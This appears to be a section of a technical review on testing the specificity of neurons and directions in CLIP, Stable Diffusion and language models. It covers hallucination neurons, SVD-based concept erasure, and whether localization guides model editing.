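Neurons that serve several concepts make specificity harder to test. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, examined the hidden feed-forward neurons of CLIP's image encoder. Ablating single neurons revealed little, because many neurons encode the same concept. The researchers instead calculated what each neuron adds to the encoder's output by way of the attention heads in later layers:

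$$\phi(I) = \sum_{\ell,h,i} \big(p_i(I)\,a_i^{\ell,h}(I)\big)\,\big(P\,W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\,w\big)$$

For picture I, p_i is the neuron's activation at position i, and a_i is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to that position when it updates the output token. The second bracket contains the neuron's outgoing weights w, the head's combined value and output matrix W_VO, and the final projection P, and is the same for every picture. If the activation is 4 and the attention is 0.25, the head adds this fixed vector multiplied by 4 × 0.25 = 1.

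Replacing these contributions with their averages for all layer 9 neurons reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Mean-ablating the neurons themselves reduced it only to 52.3%, a smaller drop that Gandelsman and colleagues attribute to self-repair by the rest of the network.

Each neuron significantly affected fewer than 2% of pictures. To describe these effects in words, the team approximated each neuron's main output direction by a weighted sum of CLIP's text vectors. The descriptions for a single neuron often had little in common. For neuron 2914, they included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and, from a list of common words, "yacht" and "cirrus". Neuron 391 matched a wooden sled and a wooden cutting board but also beach accessories, so someone who tested it only on wooden objects would mistake it for a wood neuron.

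The neurons' extra meanings affected how CLIP classified images. When the team generated pictures combining one object with unrelated things that shared neurons with the wrong class, CLIP often misclassified the pictures.

An average score over assorted captions could easily miss damage to so few pictures. A better test would be to search a wide range of prompts for the ones that activate the neuron most, whatever their subject, and inspect those pictures. Because CLIP's image encoder recognises pictures rather than generating them, these results can't show how common such neurons are in a denoising network. But they make it unsafe to assume that a neuron has a single meaning.

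### Directions instead of neurons

A neuron can also look unspecific because a function lies along a direction that combines several neurons. In this invented example, the grain has strength t = 4 and the subject has strength s = 2. Each of two neurons carries both, with h₁ = t + s = 6 and h₂ = t − s = 2. Later layers recover the grain as (h₁ + h₂)/2 = 4 and the subject as (h₁ − h₂)/2 = 2.

| Edit (invented data) | h₁, h₂ | Grain | Subject |
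|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Zero the first neuron | 0, 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Zero the second neuron | 6, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove the direction (1, 1) | 2, −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove the direction (1, −1) | 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |

Editing either neuron changes both properties, but editing along each of the two directions changes a different property and leaves the other intact, which is a perfect double dissociation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* also tests for dissociations, by ablating subspaces (sets of directions) in recurrent networks with 256 units.

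Bae and colleagues looked for such directions in the cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion. They used singular value decomposition to split each head's combined value and output matrix into channels, each with a text direction u_k, a strength σ_k and an image direction v_k. The text directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the image directions, so removing one channel doesn't change what the others transmit, as in the example above. Because the decomposition uses only the weights, the researchers could choose among the directions but couldn't shape them to fit their prompts.

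To choose channels for Van Gogh's style, they averaged the token encodings of "a mountain in Van Gogh style" and of "a mountain", and scored every channel by

$$\big|\,\sigma_k\,(\bar c_{\text{style}} - \bar c_{\text{plain}})\cdot u_k\,\big|.$$

Suppose a channel has a strength of 3, and the two encodings have components of 2 and 0.5 along its text direction. Its score is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. A channel with a strength of 10 and components of 1 and 0.9 scores only 1. Bae and colleagues ranked the channels of all the heads together and took the top few per cent as the set S. They then scaled those channels:

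$$\tilde W = W + (\alpha - 1)\sum_{k\in S}\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Setting α to 0 removes the channels, and setting it above 1 strengthens them. In a further test, the team kept the selected channels and set all the others to zero.

Removing a channel is a form of zero ablation. In the example, the channel transmits 6 for the style prompt and 1.5 for the plain one, and removing it sets both to zero. An edit that kept the 1.5 would test the style more precisely.

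The study is unusual in testing both necessity and sufficiency. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, removing the top 15–20% of the channels for nudity produced clothed figures or empty scenes. Keeping only the channels selected for Van Gogh produced his patterns without a scene, and keeping only those for neon light produced glowing outlines. Keeping only the nudity channels produced complete human figures with their surroundings, so these channels probably carry much of what the model needs to draw people in general.

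The sets of channels for different concepts overlapped fairly little, although those for Van Gogh and Monet overlapped more. This fits the damage that other erasure methods did to the styles of related painters.

Bae and colleagues also removed 20% of the channels in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried five sets of prompts designed to elicit nudity. On the hardest set, the share of pictures in which a detector found nudity fell from 97.9% to 41.1%. On I2P, an easier set, it fell from 25.0% to 4.2%. SLD-Strong, which steers the picture away from unwanted content during generation, did better on all five sets.

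Removing a fifth of all the channels is a large edit, and removing more than 30% could lower the quality of the whole image. The comparisons cover other erasure methods but not the removal of a random fifth of the channels. So there is good evidence that these channels matter for nudity, but weaker evidence that they are specific to it.

### Two tests of "hallucination neurons"

Language models hallucinate when they state falsehoods fluently and confidently. Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons predict when it will hallucinate, and that scaling these neurons changes its behaviour. They found the neurons by training a classifier with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, then keeping the neurons with nonzero weights.

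Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, propose five checks for claims like this:

1. Look for unselected neurons whose activations closely match those of the selected ones.
2. Repeat the selection on resampled data and compare the sets.
3. Retrain the classifier with a penalty that spreads weight across similar neurons, and see whether the same ones come out on top.
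4. Scale the selected neurons, and compare the effect with that of random neurons from the same layers.
5. Repeat the selection on other datasets and models.

They applied the checks to Gemma 3 4B, a model with 348,160 feed-forward neurons, on three sets of questions. The classifiers predicted hallucination with AUROCs of 0.81 for trivia, 0.97 for biomedical questions and 0.63 for web questions. But 19 of the 22 selected neurons were correlated above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When two neurons are nearly interchangeable, the classifier needs only one, and small chance variations in the data can determine which one it selects.

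The other checks supported the same conclusion. The sets selected from resampled data had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.45 to 0.69, and the alternative penalty ranked at most a quarter of the selected neurons at the top. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question.

Cavus and colleagues consider the fourth check a success, because silencing the neurons had a statistically significant effect. The figures below give the percentage of correct answers, and the MedGemma model is a medical version of Gemma:

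| Model and questions | No edit | Silenced | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

However, the significance test compares silencing with no edit, not with silencing random neurons. On trivia, silencing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the selected neurons. Accuracy also fell whether the researchers silenced the selected neurons or doubled their activations. If these neurons mainly caused false answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy. The selection may have included some neurons associated with correct answers, so a rise wasn't certain, but the pattern also fits mild general damage. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the model's other abilities and can't rule this out.

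Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found no effect. They trained classifiers on six kinds of task, including law, finance and code, in five models. The average AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.783 on the kind of task used for training but 0.563 on the others. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so activity associated with errors in code was associated with correct answers to moral questions.

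They then multiplied the predictive neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 in three of the models, using 200 new questions for each kind of task. Silencing the neurons changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by 0.06. Neither change was significant, and scaling random neurons had practically no effect. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are good markers of hallucination but don't control it by themselves. They also note that Gao and colleagues measured a different outcome, the model's tendency to comply too readily, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

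Most of these checks also apply to image models. A researcher can repeat a search for wood-grain neurons with resampled prompts, new seeds and other wooden objects, then compare the neurons found each time. The warning about interchangeable neurons applies most to methods such as NeMo, which narrow their selection to as few neurons as possible. A method that ranks neurons individually would tend to keep all the interchangeable ones.

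Vaddi and Vaddi's null result is less likely to recur in diffusion models. They made their language models choose the most probable word every time, so an edit that shifted the probabilities without changing the top choice did not change the text. An image can change slightly, and later denoising steps can amplify a small early change. Scaling almost any group of neurons may therefore change the image, and the difficulty is showing that it changed the grain more than anything else.

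### Finding a function and choosing where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested the assumption that a function should be edited where it was located. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could state correctly. For each fact, the researchers used causal tracing to measure how strongly a layer's activations could restore the right answer. They also rewrote weights in that layer, using an editing method called ROME, to make the model give a false answer.

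In most layers, the tracing results had almost no correlation with editing success. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the team also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that has built up in others. On this view, tracing finds where the model carries a fact, but that need not be the best place to change it. They studied only short factual prompts in English, and no model larger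 than GPT-J.

In the later paper *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) partly disagree. They confirm that methods such as causal tracing, which measure only the effect on the output, often give edits no better than fine-tuning the whole model. But they got better results by first working out how the model recalls a fact. In three language models, they distinguished the layers that look up an athlete's sport from later parts that turn this information into an answer, and fine-tuned only the lookup layers.

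With these edits, the new answer carried over to multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than with any other choice of location. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on half of the erased facts and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. But when they changed the sport of every athlete in one sport, most choices of location worked about equally well.

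The same test could be useful for image models. After erasing Van Gogh's style, a researcher could retrain the model on a few of his paintings and check whether the style also returns for his other paintings. If it does, the edit probably blocked access to the style without removing it.

Two papers from 2026 continue the debate. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that ablating particular attention heads can remove a targeted ability. *From Latents to Wires* argues that an edit should act on the components that produce the target while the model is running.

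Another problem is that functions can move during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models and tracked which components mattered for a task. The important connections shifted considerably, more in the attention layers than in the feed-forward layers, even for tasks the models had already mastered. Training only the components that mattered at the start could therefore freeze the ones that would have taken on the task later.

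Erasure methods that locate a concept and then fine-tune only that location, as CeFlune does, could run into the same problem. Basu and colleagues found the same style and object layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its fine-tuned variant OpenJourney. This is the closest evidence in image models on whether locations move, but layers are too coarse to show whether the neurons inside them kept their roles.
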